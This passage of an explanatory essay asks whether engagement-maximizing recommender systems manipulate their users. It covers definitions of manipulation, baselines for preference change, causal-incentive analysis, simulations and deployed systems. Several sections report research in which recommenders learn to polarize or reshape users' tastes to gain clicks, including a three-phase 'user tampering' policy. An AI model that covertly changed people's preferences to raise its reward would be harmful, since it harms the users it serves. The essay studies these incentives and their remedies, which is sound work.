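Russell also says that feeds manipulate people. This goes further than saying they change preferences, since a good teacher changes what her pupils want without manipulating them. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. All of them have trouble with some cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, guilt trips and nagging don't qualify, because the target almost always notices them. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include graphic warnings about smoking.

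The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". His earlier definition, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), was broader and counted any statement or action that did not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity. Very few thumbnails engage it, so the earlier definition could cover nearly all of them, even a pleasant photograph of a lake that doesn't disrespect the viewer's capacity to choose.

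In the Harvard Gazette, Sunstein applies his view to feeds. He says manipulators exploit people's lack of information or their biases, such as limited attention and a focus on the short term. He also likes recommendation algorithms, he says, and is grateful when one recommends a new book on constitutional law. On his account, whether ranking by predicted response is manipulative depends on why the response is likely. In the two-selves model, a company would be manipulating its users if it lengthened visits by making posts harder to turn off, but not if it did so by offering better posts.

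*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four properties that a definition of manipulation might use, without settling on one definition. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. The influence is *covert* to the degree that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The paper also cites a proposal that an action causes *harm* to someone if they would have been better off on balance without it.

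They find a difficulty with each. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Covertness seems necessary to them, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But hardly anyone understands how a feed works, so almost any feed is covert to some degree, and it's unclear how much ignorance is enough for it to count as manipulation. The guilt trip also doesn't fit this scheme. Its target sees what is going on and doesn't agree to it, yet few people would call it coercion. Ashton and Franklin drop the covertness requirement and hold that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. The difficulty with harm is that deciding which changes in someone's beliefs or tastes are harmful means taking a moral position, and often a political one.

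### Manipulation by a system without intentions

Many of the definitions of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy require the manipulator to have an intention, such as misleading the target or interfering with their reasoning, and a ranking model has no such intentions.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues answer that intent, in their sense, describes how a system selects its actions and implies nothing about whether it has a mind. To look for it, they suggest altering the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether its behaviour adapts, a method borrowed from work on how to recognize an agent. For step (4), that means asking whether training would still favour extreme posts if they changed nobody's views. A system that would still show them may harm its users just as much, but it would not intend, in this sense, to change their views.

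A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent could include accidental harm. A recommender that occasionally tries posts at random to see what happens might show someone a sequence that changes him for the worse. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think a definition that called this manipulation would be too loose. Intent also matters in law. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) discuss a ban on manipulative techniques used "purposefully", and they include intent to exclude systems that manipulate only incidentally.

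One could instead look for the intention in the people responsible. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that intention can be imputed to an AI system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, or its foreseeable effects, much as negligence depends on what harm someone should have foreseen. Its example is a platform whose features, including engaging recommendations, keep users there when they want to leave. They may lose an evening meant for laundry or, over time, years. On this approach, even a myopic feed can be a tool for manipulation if the company knows its effects and keeps it running.

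Step (4) of Russell's argument requires intent in the planning sense, while foreseeable effects matter for step (5), which concerns who is to blame. Evidence that a company foresaw harm and tolerated it would be damning, but it wouldn't show that any algorithm had learned to alter its users' preferences.

### Changed compared with what?

Every feed, even a chronological one, influences the people who use it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues write that anyone who says a system influenced someone has to answer the question "relative to what?" Researchers have proposed several baselines, and the same person can count as influenced under one but not under another.

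Suppose a listener choosing between a jazz track and a pop track picks the jazz 5% of the time in January and 60% of the time after a year with a music recommender. Without the recommender she would have reached 20%, because her new flatmate plays jazz. If asked, she would say she'd like to enjoy the two equally, which would put her at 50%. She has moved 55 percentage points from her initial preferences, and the recommender accounts for 40 of them. But judged by the preferences she endorses, the recommender has helped her, since she is now 10 points above them and would otherwise have been 30 points below.

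The simplest baseline is a user's initial preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) call this baseline "very crude" in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, the paper that Russell cited to the Senate. People change all the time, often for the better, and a system built to keep their preferences at the starting point would try to prevent this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob starts out as an ordinary user, respecting his initial preferences means leaving him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, the same rule means keeping him one, and even pulling him back if he later changes his mind.

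Serving someone's initial preferences doesn't necessarily preserve them either. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he will hate it. An assistant that continued to serve his original ambition would keep him writing poetry even though it made him miserable.

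The second baseline is how a user's preferences would have changed without the recommender, since flatmates, ageing and the news also influence them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say this baseline would ideally describe how her preferences would develop if she could see and process all the available content. Nobody can do that, so they instead use how her preferences would develop under a recommender that shows items at random. In a simulation, they penalize systems that shift users' preferences away from this baseline.

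But "without the recommender" has no single meaning. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether it should mean random items, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit used a chronological list, whereas experiments in which people are persuaded to stay off social media compare it with whatever they do instead. The same feed could do badly on one comparison and well on the other. The path people would have taken without the recommender also isn't necessarily a good one. If a user would have become more partisan through talk radio, a feed that kept her moderate would count as having distorted her preferences.

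The third baseline relies on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to enjoy mushrooms would change his preferences in a way he welcomes. They argue that measuring cause and effect can't distinguish this from an unwelcome change, so a recommender has to learn what its users want to want. People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call "preference-change preferences." For example, someone may be glad to acquire a taste by learning about it but object to acquiring it through subliminal messages.

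Relying on endorsement is a problem because a feed can change what users endorse too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change everything else with the user's approval. Endorsement can also depend on when the user is asked. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues' paper, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health is easier than continuing to encourage her, so it soothes them. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. She now approves of the change, though she would have been horrified by it when she gave the instruction.

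Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement from the later point of view. On its own, this test would excuse Alice's assistant, but they combine it with other limits, including one on manipulation. Some philosophers appeal instead to what a person would want after calm reflection with full information. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions already assumes a meta-preference, since some people feel that their truest preferences emerge when they are emotional. Carroll, Foote and colleagues try to avoid choosing between a person's selves. They allow a system to act only if this would serve every version of the person it could bring about at least as well as having no system would. Bob's two versions disagree about conspiracy videos, so the system would have to do nothing.

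Of these baselines, only the second addresses the causal question of whether a recommender changed someone, and only if the researcher says what the feed is being compared with. Whether the change was bad for her is a separate question. Her endorsement is useful evidence, but it can't settle that question alone.

### Four cases

The jazz listener resembles Kanwal and Tran's opening example, in which YouTube turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. Her preference has changed, because she now picks jazz from the same pair of tracks. The recommender may have had an incentive to change it, if jazz fans listen for longer, and she probably didn't know what it was doing. Yet it would be odd to say that it manipulated her. She is pleased with the result, and she could hear each track and judge it for herself, which on Sunstein's account rules out manipulation unless the service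 exploited some weakness. Under a definition that used only incentive and covertness, her recommender would count as manipulative.

If the example involved the news outlets of one political party instead of jazz, the numbers and the mathematics could be identical, but most people would react differently. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the same point about Bob: changing the story can make the same influence look desirable, so the formal structure alone may not settle what the system should do. The first question about the news reader is whether her preference has changed at all. If the feed has stopped showing her the other side's outlets, but she would still read them if they appeared, only what she is offered has changed. If it has taught her falsehoods, her beliefs have changed. If she now finds the other side's articles unbearable whatever they say, her preference has shifted, and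 she will very likely endorse the shift. Under Sunstein's definition, we would at least ask how this happened, for instance whether the feed took advantage of her not knowing what it left out.

A teenager led to dieting videos may be harmed even if her preferences don't change. Suppose she already wishes she were thinner. She lingers on one video about dieting, a myopic system predicts that she will linger on the next, and within a month her feed contains little else. She wants what she wanted before, but she is eating less and feels worse. The system didn't plan to change her, so it hasn't manipulated her in the planning sense of intent, even though this may be the most harmful of the four cases. Under the standard of foreseeable harm, a company that knew how such feeds affect teenagers would still be responsible. If the videos also persuaded her that she ought to want to be thin, her endorsement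 of that preference would be a very weak defence.

The last user asks to be influenced. He is tired of short clips and wants a feed that will get him to enjoy long articles. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a similar request, from someone who wants a recommender to influence him to learn more mathematics. The system has both an incentive to change the user and a plan for doing so, more clearly than in the other three cases, and a rule that penalized every departure from his initial preferences would prevent it from helping him. This isn't manipulation, because he knows about the influence and has agreed to it. But he agreed to an aim, and perhaps not to every means of reaching it, such as a feed that shamed him whenever he opened a clip. And if he asks for the clips back after three weeks, that raises Alice's problem of whether the system should follow his earlier request or his later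 one.

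## Why an engagement maximizer could gain by changing its users

The man who wanted to enjoy long articles asked his feed to change him. According to step (3) of Russell's argument, an engagement maximizer can also gain by changing people who never asked for it. Because this claim is about incentives, a small calculation can test it.

Suppose a user with mixed tastes clicks on half of the items that match them. The system could instead show her videos from a narrow genre, such as tractor restoration. She clicks on only 30% of these at first, but each showing has a 20% chance of making her a fan, and a fan clicks on them 80% of the time. By the t-th showing, the chance that she is not yet a fan is 0.8^(t − 1). Over T showings the expected clicks are therefore:

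always matched = 0.5T

always narrow = 0.8T − 2.5 × (1 − 0.8^T)

| Showings (T) | Always matched | Always narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 2.96 |
| 7 | 3.50 | 3.62 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 13.53 |

Narrow items get more total clicks than matched items only if there are at least 7 showings. If each showing had only a 2% chance of making her a fan, it would take at least 57. Whether the system gains by changing her therefore depends on how far ahead its objective reaches, how easily she changes, and how often she would click as a fan. If fans clicked on tractor videos only half the time, the system would never gain by changing her.

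A system that could tell whether she had become a fan would gain sooner, because it could try one narrow item and go back to matched ones if she hadn't. In 5 showings, it would average 2.54 clicks, compared with 2.5 from showing only matched items. If the chance of change were 2%, it would need at least 35 showings to get more clicks than matched items alone.

A long-horizon system can have a reason to change people without having a reason to make them extreme, because the calculation doesn't depend on the new taste being narrow. Suppose instead that she watches only tractor videos, clicks on half of them, and might come to enjoy a wide range of subjects if the system kept offering them. With the same numbers, the system would broaden her tastes. Some engineers expect this to be the usual direction. *RecoMind* (2025), a paper on training recommenders by reinforcement learning, attributes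 repetitive and narrow content to systems that predict only immediate feedback, and proposes a longer horizon as the solution. Pinterest engineers added a reward for getting people to use the site for things beyond their established interests, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that this and related rewards improved engagement and retention in live tests.

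### Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to look for such incentives without numerical data. The analyst draws a diagram of the system's decision, its reward and the variables between them, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the paper's recommender example, the decision is which posts to show and the reward is clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third runs from those opinions to the clicks.

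They prove that an incentive to influence something is possible exactly when one can follow the arrows from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. The user's opinions meet this condition, but those she held before she opened the app do not. Those earlier opinions affect what she clicks on, and the system would do better if it could alter them, but no arrow leads to them from the posts it shows her.

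Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, because controlling the variable is a means of getting reward. Their definition uses a thought experiment in which the posts stay the same, but the user has the opinions that a different choice of posts would have produced. The incentive exists if this change alters the expected clicks under every optimal policy. The definition excludes side effects. If the posts also ruin the user's sleep, but her sleep doesn't affect her clicks, the system has no incentive to keep her awake, even if every optimal policy does so.

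For a myopic system the path is missing, because tomorrow's clicks are not part of its reward. The test therefore makes precise the claim that a myopic feed changes people only by accident. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the test to intention, in the planning sense, and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. The diagram for the tractor example is the same whether the chance of becoming a fan is 20% or 2%, and it would be the same even if fans clicked no more than anyone else. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. The method also requires the analyst to know which arrows to draw.

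Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that it is very hard to design a system without the path through users' opinions. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because he likes politics and the other because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics. A correct diagram therefore needs a variable for interests that the system can't observe, and recommendations can change those interests. Removing past clicks from the system's information would break the path, but the system could then no longer learn how its recommendations turned out.

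### Whether training finds the incentive

An incentive can exist without a system acting on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. Designers often rely on keeping an incentive hidden, for example by making a recommender myopic, and Krueger and colleagues tested how well this works.

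In one test, a simple learner plays repeated rounds against its own previous move, choosing each time to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's score but takes one point off the next. Steady cooperation therefore averages 0 points a round, and steady defection averages −0.5. The learner's objective covers only the current round, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it did.

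Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The learners now often cooperated, although the reward for each round was unchanged. Cooperating in one round made the next round better for the learner, so those that happened to cooperate tended to score higher at the end of an interval, and the outer loop copied them. Larger populations and shorter intervals made cooperation more common. Even without an outer loop, another standard algorithm, set to ignore all future reward, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so it credited its current cooperation with benefits that came from having cooperated before.

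A company's live tests of competing ranking systems are also a kind of outer loop. The comparison is loose because the experiment used tiny learners and copied them many times, but the result shows that a myopic objective doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

They also built a toy news recommender with several types of users, each with its own interests and loyalty to the service. Users become more interested in the topic of whichever article the system puts on top, and those who dislike that article come back less often. The system is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Adding the outer loop made the predictions more accurate sooner, and it made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Part of the gain therefore came from driving users away, not from changing what they wanted. At the same level of accuracy, the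 outer loop caused more drift than training without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their simulated recommender a long horizon from the start. It makes 30 political recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The most left-wing user in training clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the rest. Users' click rates change only when they see posts from the opposing side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on studies suggesting that large amounts of opposing content can make people more partisan.

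The recommender had no information about the rule. It recorded only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on. For left-wing users it learned a policy with three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it was dealing with.
2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, though she rarely clicked on them.
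3. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which she now clicked on more than before.

Suppose each right-wing post raised her left-wing click rate by a tenth. Seven of them would then take that rate from 40% to the ceiling. The recommender would lose about two clicks by showing those seven posts, but gain about eight on the remaining 23.

The policy reversed the sides for right-wing users, and it worked the same way on users it hadn't been trained on. Recommendations for the centrist, whom no post could polarize, stayed close to his initial tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans say such a system exploits "user tampering". Their definition is the test suggested for step (4): whether training would have produced the same policy if posts changed nobody's views. It probably wouldn't have here, since there would have been little reason to keep showing right-wing posts to someone who had shown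 she didn't like them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as many clicks as the polarizing policy. They find it worrying that training kept converging on the polarizing policy when others were nearly as good. But about a third of the random posts would come from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarized its users somewhat. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how many clicks a recommender would lose by not polarizing anyone.

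In both studies the change in users was a means to engagement or accuracy, but an operator could also make it the goal. In a master's thesis that builds on this work, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards for polarizing or depolarizing their users. Sparr doesn't claim that anyone is doing this now, or even that current systems could.

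### The simulation that Russell cited

In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders with different time horizons. Their simulated users choose items from a short list, usually ones that fit their tastes. Each list also leads users to expect more of the same, and their tastes then shift towards what such a feed would satisfy. They give up some enjoyment by their present standards in return for more enjoyment later.

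A long-horizon recommender trained on these users drove nearly all of them to similar tastes. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues judged the results by adding together the value of the items users chose under three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

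| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By tastes under random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-horizon | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The left-hand column shows engagement, on which the long-horizon system beat the myopic one by 31%. On the combined measure, it did 35% worse than the myopic system. The myopic system did 40% worse than a long-horizon system with a penalty for serving items that users would not have valued under the other two sets of tastes.

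The penalized system led as expected, because it was trained to maximize the combined measure. The comparison between the two unpenalized systems is more informative. The long-horizon system got more engagement, but the items it served had slightly negative value by its users' original standards, which engagement figures alone would not have shown.

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose the setting behind these numbers so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. All three research teams wrote the rules for how their users change, and the rules conflict. In the toy news recommender, seeing left-wing articles makes a user more interested in them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, seeing right-wing articles makes a user more interested in left-wing ones. A system trained on one kind of user would use the wrong tactics on the other. The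 experiments show that ordinary training methods can find and exploit a way to change users if one exists, but the researchers had to assume how real people change and how quickly.

### How a myopic system can change people anyway

The myopic recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation shifted its users' preferences without any incentive to do so. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) analyses a model in which this happens very easily. The model represents a person's tastes and an item's features as arrows of length 1. Her affinity for the item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When she consumes an item she likes, her tastes turn towards it, and they turn further the more she likes it. When she consumes an item she dislikes, her tastes turn away from it.

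If the system keeps showing her the same item, her affinity c changes from its starting value c₀ according to:

1/c² − 1 = (1/c₀² − 1) / (1 + η)^(2t)

Here t is the number of showings and η measures how impressionable she is. Suppose η is 0.1, and she starts with an affinity of 0.20 for chess and 0.19 for cookery, two unrelated subjects. A myopic system shows her chess because it scores slightly higher, and keeps showing it because chess remains the best choice for the next click at every step. Her affinity for chess is 0.47 after 10 showings, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30, by which time her affinity for cookery has fallen to 0.05.

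Under Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition, this system would not be tampering, because it would have shown her chess every time even if her tastes had never changed. She has still changed just as much as if it had planned to change her. Planning makes a difference only when changing someone means fewer clicks now, as with the tractor videos or the right-wing posts. When the item that changes her is also the one she most wants to click on, a myopic system and a long-horizon system can make the same recommendations.

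The loop can also occur without the person changing. Dean and Morgenstern summarize earlier simulations in which a recommender learns from clicks that its own choices produced and fails to correct for this. Popular items can then become more popular because the system keeps showing them, and recommendations can grow more alike when users are unsure what they would enjoy. They also cite evidence that people get bored with very similar recommendations, which works against these effects. Their model leaves out boredom, so it probably makes tastes look easier to capture than they are.

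### Whether predictability supplies the incentive

Russell attributes the gain to predictability, and he expects people with extreme views to be more predictable. None of these simulations tests whether they are.

Carroll and colleagues come closest to testing whether a recommender gains when its users are more predictable. They made simulated users with tastes in two particular ranges choose less randomly. These users more consistently pick the items that suit them best, so a recommender that knows their tastes can get more engagement from them. The result supports the claim that if some tastes make people choose more consistently, a long-horizon system can gain by moving people towards those tastes. But the researchers decided which tastes had this effect. They also represented tastes as directions on a circle, so no taste was more extreme than another.

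The toy news recommender rewards predictability more directly, because it is scored on the accuracy of its predictions. But this score also favours users who reliably click on almost nothing, and such users don't help a feed that maximizes clicks.

Carroll and colleagues mention two other possible sources of the incentive. One is the supply of content. If a platform has thousands of good football videos and only a handful about curling, it can gain by turning curling fans into football fans. This would push people towards the mainstream, or at least towards whatever creators produce most. The other is how strong a user's tastes are. A keen fan may click more than a mild one, even if her clicks are no easier to predict. This is the source of the gain in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, where polarized users click on more of their own side's posts.

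Strength of taste is arguably a more likely reason than predictability for a recommender to move users toward political extremes, because it requires only that strong partisans click on more political posts than moderates do. To separate the two, a researcher would have to show both groups the same posts and measure how often they click and how well a model predicts their clicks.

An engagement maximizer may also gain by forming habits in its users. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a model for audio recommendations whose designers assume that good recommendations work over the long term by forming "item-level listening habits". The model forecasts how strongly a listener will keep returning to an item, so a recommendation can get credit for starting a habit. A habit can form without changing what a person prefers, as when a man gets used to tapping a chess video after dinner.

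A system may also have little need to change anyone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates users with fixed preferences and fixed weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Each day a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. When a recommender given both the preferences and the weaknesses always picked the video the user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77% of the videos. When a recommender picked the video they would most enjoy, they finished about 46%. After allowing for what else they could have done with the time, users lost about 2.4 points of value per video with the first recommender and gained about 3 with the second, on an arbitrary scale. The gap in viewing arose without any change in preferences or any planning by the recommender. This fits Freitas-Groff's suspicion that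 simpler gains would be much larger than the gain from changing people.

### Removing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for her real clicks. The system would then no longer be rewarded for changing her opinions, but it would still be rewarded for finding posts that suit her. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. If she becomes interested in politics after talking to friends, the system will keep recommending posts that suit her old interests. Updating the model from her recent clicks would solve this, but it would also reward the system for changing her opinions again.

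*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes the idea. Its objective gives the system credit only for effects that occur through approved causal paths. It compares each action with a default action and lets the protected variable, here the user's opinions, develop naturally. To calculate this, designers need a causal model of how posts affect opinions and clicks, which the simulations had to make up.

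Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive by regularly moving each learner to a different copy of its environment, so that any change a learner caused would benefit another learner instead. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in their simple tests but worked badly in the toy news recommender.

All of these methods remove the reward for changing people, but they don't prevent change. Krueger and colleagues think this is often preferable, since nobody should want a system that works to stop good arguments from persuading people. But these methods wouldn't help the chess viewer, because the system that changed her had no incentive to do so.

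Carroll and colleagues' proposed penalty applies to the shift itself, so it can restrain a myopic system too. It needs an estimate of how users will change, and they showed that a model could learn this from records of past choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalized one's total, at 7.2 instead of 3.4. The penalty also depends on the baseline. In earlier work that Dean and Morgenstern describe, people whose tastes turn towards what they like end up polarized even if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content. If real people behaved this way, a penalty that kept them close to the path they would follow under random recommendations would let them polarize.

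Dean and Morgenstern's own method chooses a mix of items meant to keep a person's tastes, on average, close to where they started. It works if the available content is varied enough and the person's initial tastes are known. Learning those tastes is difficult because each item shown to find out what the person likes also changes their tastes slightly.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest that the part of the system representing the user could optimize only for her immediate response, while other parts, representing creators or society, could plan ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans have not tested this, and the part representing the user could still set off a feedback loop.

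Any of these remedies may also reduce the platform's engagement. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the penalized system got 30% less engagement than the unpenalized long-horizon system and slightly less than the plain myopic one. They call the loss slight, but a company already using the long-horizon system would be giving up that 30% to protect its users from a change that appeared as an improvement in its own figures.

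## Whether systems in use can plan to change users

The long-horizon recommenders in these simulations had everything they needed to learn a plan for changing users: a long enough horizon, enough information about the user, and an effect on users strong enough to stand out from everything else that affects their clicks. A recommender on a real platform could learn such a plan only if it also met all three conditions.

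Platforms have plenty of information about their users. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from YouTube listed what the company knows about viewers, including their age, gender, location, subscriptions, the last hundred videos they watched and how deeply they engaged with each. Such records rarely include what a viewer wants or believes, but the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation polarized simulated users with only a count of the posts it had shown and the clicks they got. It is less clear that real systems meet the other two conditions.

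### Facebook's notifications and YouTube's experiments

In *Horizon*, Facebook engineers Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) reported that they were using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. The older system predicted how likely a notification was to lead to a click or a "meaningful interaction", combined these predictions in a weighted sum, and sent the notification if the sum was high enough. It ignored benefits that appeared long after the decision. The new system estimates the total future reward from sending the notification and from dropping it, and sends it if sending is better by a large enough margin. It is rewarded for activity on Facebook and penalized for each notification. Facebook used it for certain types of notification, and activity rose. A second version learned from several weeks of records so that it could identify Facebook page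 managers who would stay active if Facebook kept notifying them.

These systems have long horizons, but they choose only whether to interrupt someone. That gives them an obvious way to create a habit in users but little scope to change anyone's tastes or politics.

The same engineers built a tool to check whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. Among other things, it tests for a feature of the user's situation that depends on the system's actions and also predicts reward. If there isn't one, the system has nothing to plan for and can choose the best immediate action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about problems in which the present situation doesn't help predict the next one. The check closely resembles Everitt and colleagues' condition for an incentive, which is a path from the decision through the user to the reward. A recommender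 that passes the check could therefore gain by influencing something about its users, although this might be as ordinary as the number of notifications they received that day.

According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), YouTube's recommender tended to offer people more of what they had already watched, until they got bored. Researchers at Google Brain tried a reinforcement learning system called Reinforce, designed to keep people watching for longer by expanding their tastes. One of the researchers, Minmin Chen, told a conference in February 2019 that it was YouTube's most successful launch in two years, had raised views across the site by nearly 1%, and could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed her ranking of the launch. He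 said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by removing a bias towards popular videos.

Chen's remark is the closest thing to an admission that a deployed feed was built to change its users, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. In reinforcement learning, a "state" is whatever the system takes into account before its next choice, which for a recommender is largely the user's history. Watching a first woodworking video therefore changes a viewer's state even if she would have enjoyed it just as much a year ago. Chen also describes broadening people's interests, which probably makes them harder to predict, whereas Russell describes systems that make users more predictable.

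A second team at Google tested a system called SlateQ on YouTube's homepage. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) says that most practical recommenders, including the one YouTube was using there, estimated only immediate engagement. SlateQ also predicted engagement on later visits, up to an undisclosed number of days ahead. In a three-week test on a small share of users, sessions with SlateQ had consistently more engagement time than sessions with the existing system.

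SlateQ planned further ahead than the system it was compared with, but its planning was limited. It estimated a video's value by assuming that the system that had produced the training records would keep choosing the later videos. It could therefore find a single recommendation with a delayed benefit, but it would have had more trouble finding a sequence whose early steps helped only when combined with new later ones. Repeated retraining could build up such sequences. Ie and colleagues also say that very long horizons, such as the whole time a customer stays with a company, are often a problem for any reinforcement learning method.

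### Newer systems

Reinforcement learning has since become more common in recommenders, but much of it no longer accounts for rewards far in the future. OneRec, a generative recommender that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou introduced in 2025, uses one model instead of separate stages for gathering and scoring candidates. The model produces a short code that identifies a video, much as a language model produces the next word. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou first trained the model on past records and then had it propose 512 videos at a time for a sample of users. A second model scored each video by combining the chances of a click, a like, a long view and so on, and training made the first model more likely to propose the videos that scored above average.

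OneRec's reinforcement learning has a horizon of one video. The system can draw on up to 100,000 videos in a user's history, but the reward for each proposal depends only on how the user is likely to respond to that video. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes a version that composes a whole list at once, so it can take into account how the videos in a session fit together. That still falls well short of planning for how the user might change by next month. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou's shopping recommender, which serves over 400 million people a day, also takes its reward from a ranking model.

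Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, make the same criticism of OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, arguing that training brings these systems into agreement with the ranking model and does not optimize long-term reward. Their own music recommender looks ahead over the tracks in a listening session. It receives 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of the track the person hears, and each later track counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. One version simulates how the listener would respond to possible future tracks and picks the recommendation with the highest predicted total. This is literally planning, but Matveev and colleagues tested it only on recorded data and simulated responses.

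The discount factor of 0.9 limits which changes to users would benefit the system. In the earlier example of the tractor videos, suppose the system counts all future showings but discounts each later one. If each showing has a 20% chance of making the viewer a fan, converting her is the better strategy when the discount factor is above 0.77. If the chance is 2%, the factor must be above 0.97. A system that used 0.9 would therefore benefit from trying to convert only the more impressionable viewer.

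X published code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *x exposes algorithm secrets* reports. The documentation, in a copy titled *x algorithm*, describes a model based on xAI's Grok that predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways. Each post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. This is the myopic design with a larger predictive model. The notes to *Phoenix*, the part of the code containing this model, describe it as representative of the version X uses internally, apart from some changes for scale.

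| System | Where it ran | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications (2018) | Live | Several weeks of records in the version for page managers |
| YouTube's Reinforce (2019) | Live | Beyond the next video |
| SlateQ (2019) | Three-week live test on YouTube | An undisclosed number of days |
| OneRec (2025) | Live on Kuaishou | The next video |
| Matveev and colleagues' music recommender (2026) | Recorded and simulated data | One listening session |
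| X's "For You" feed (2026) | Live | The next post |

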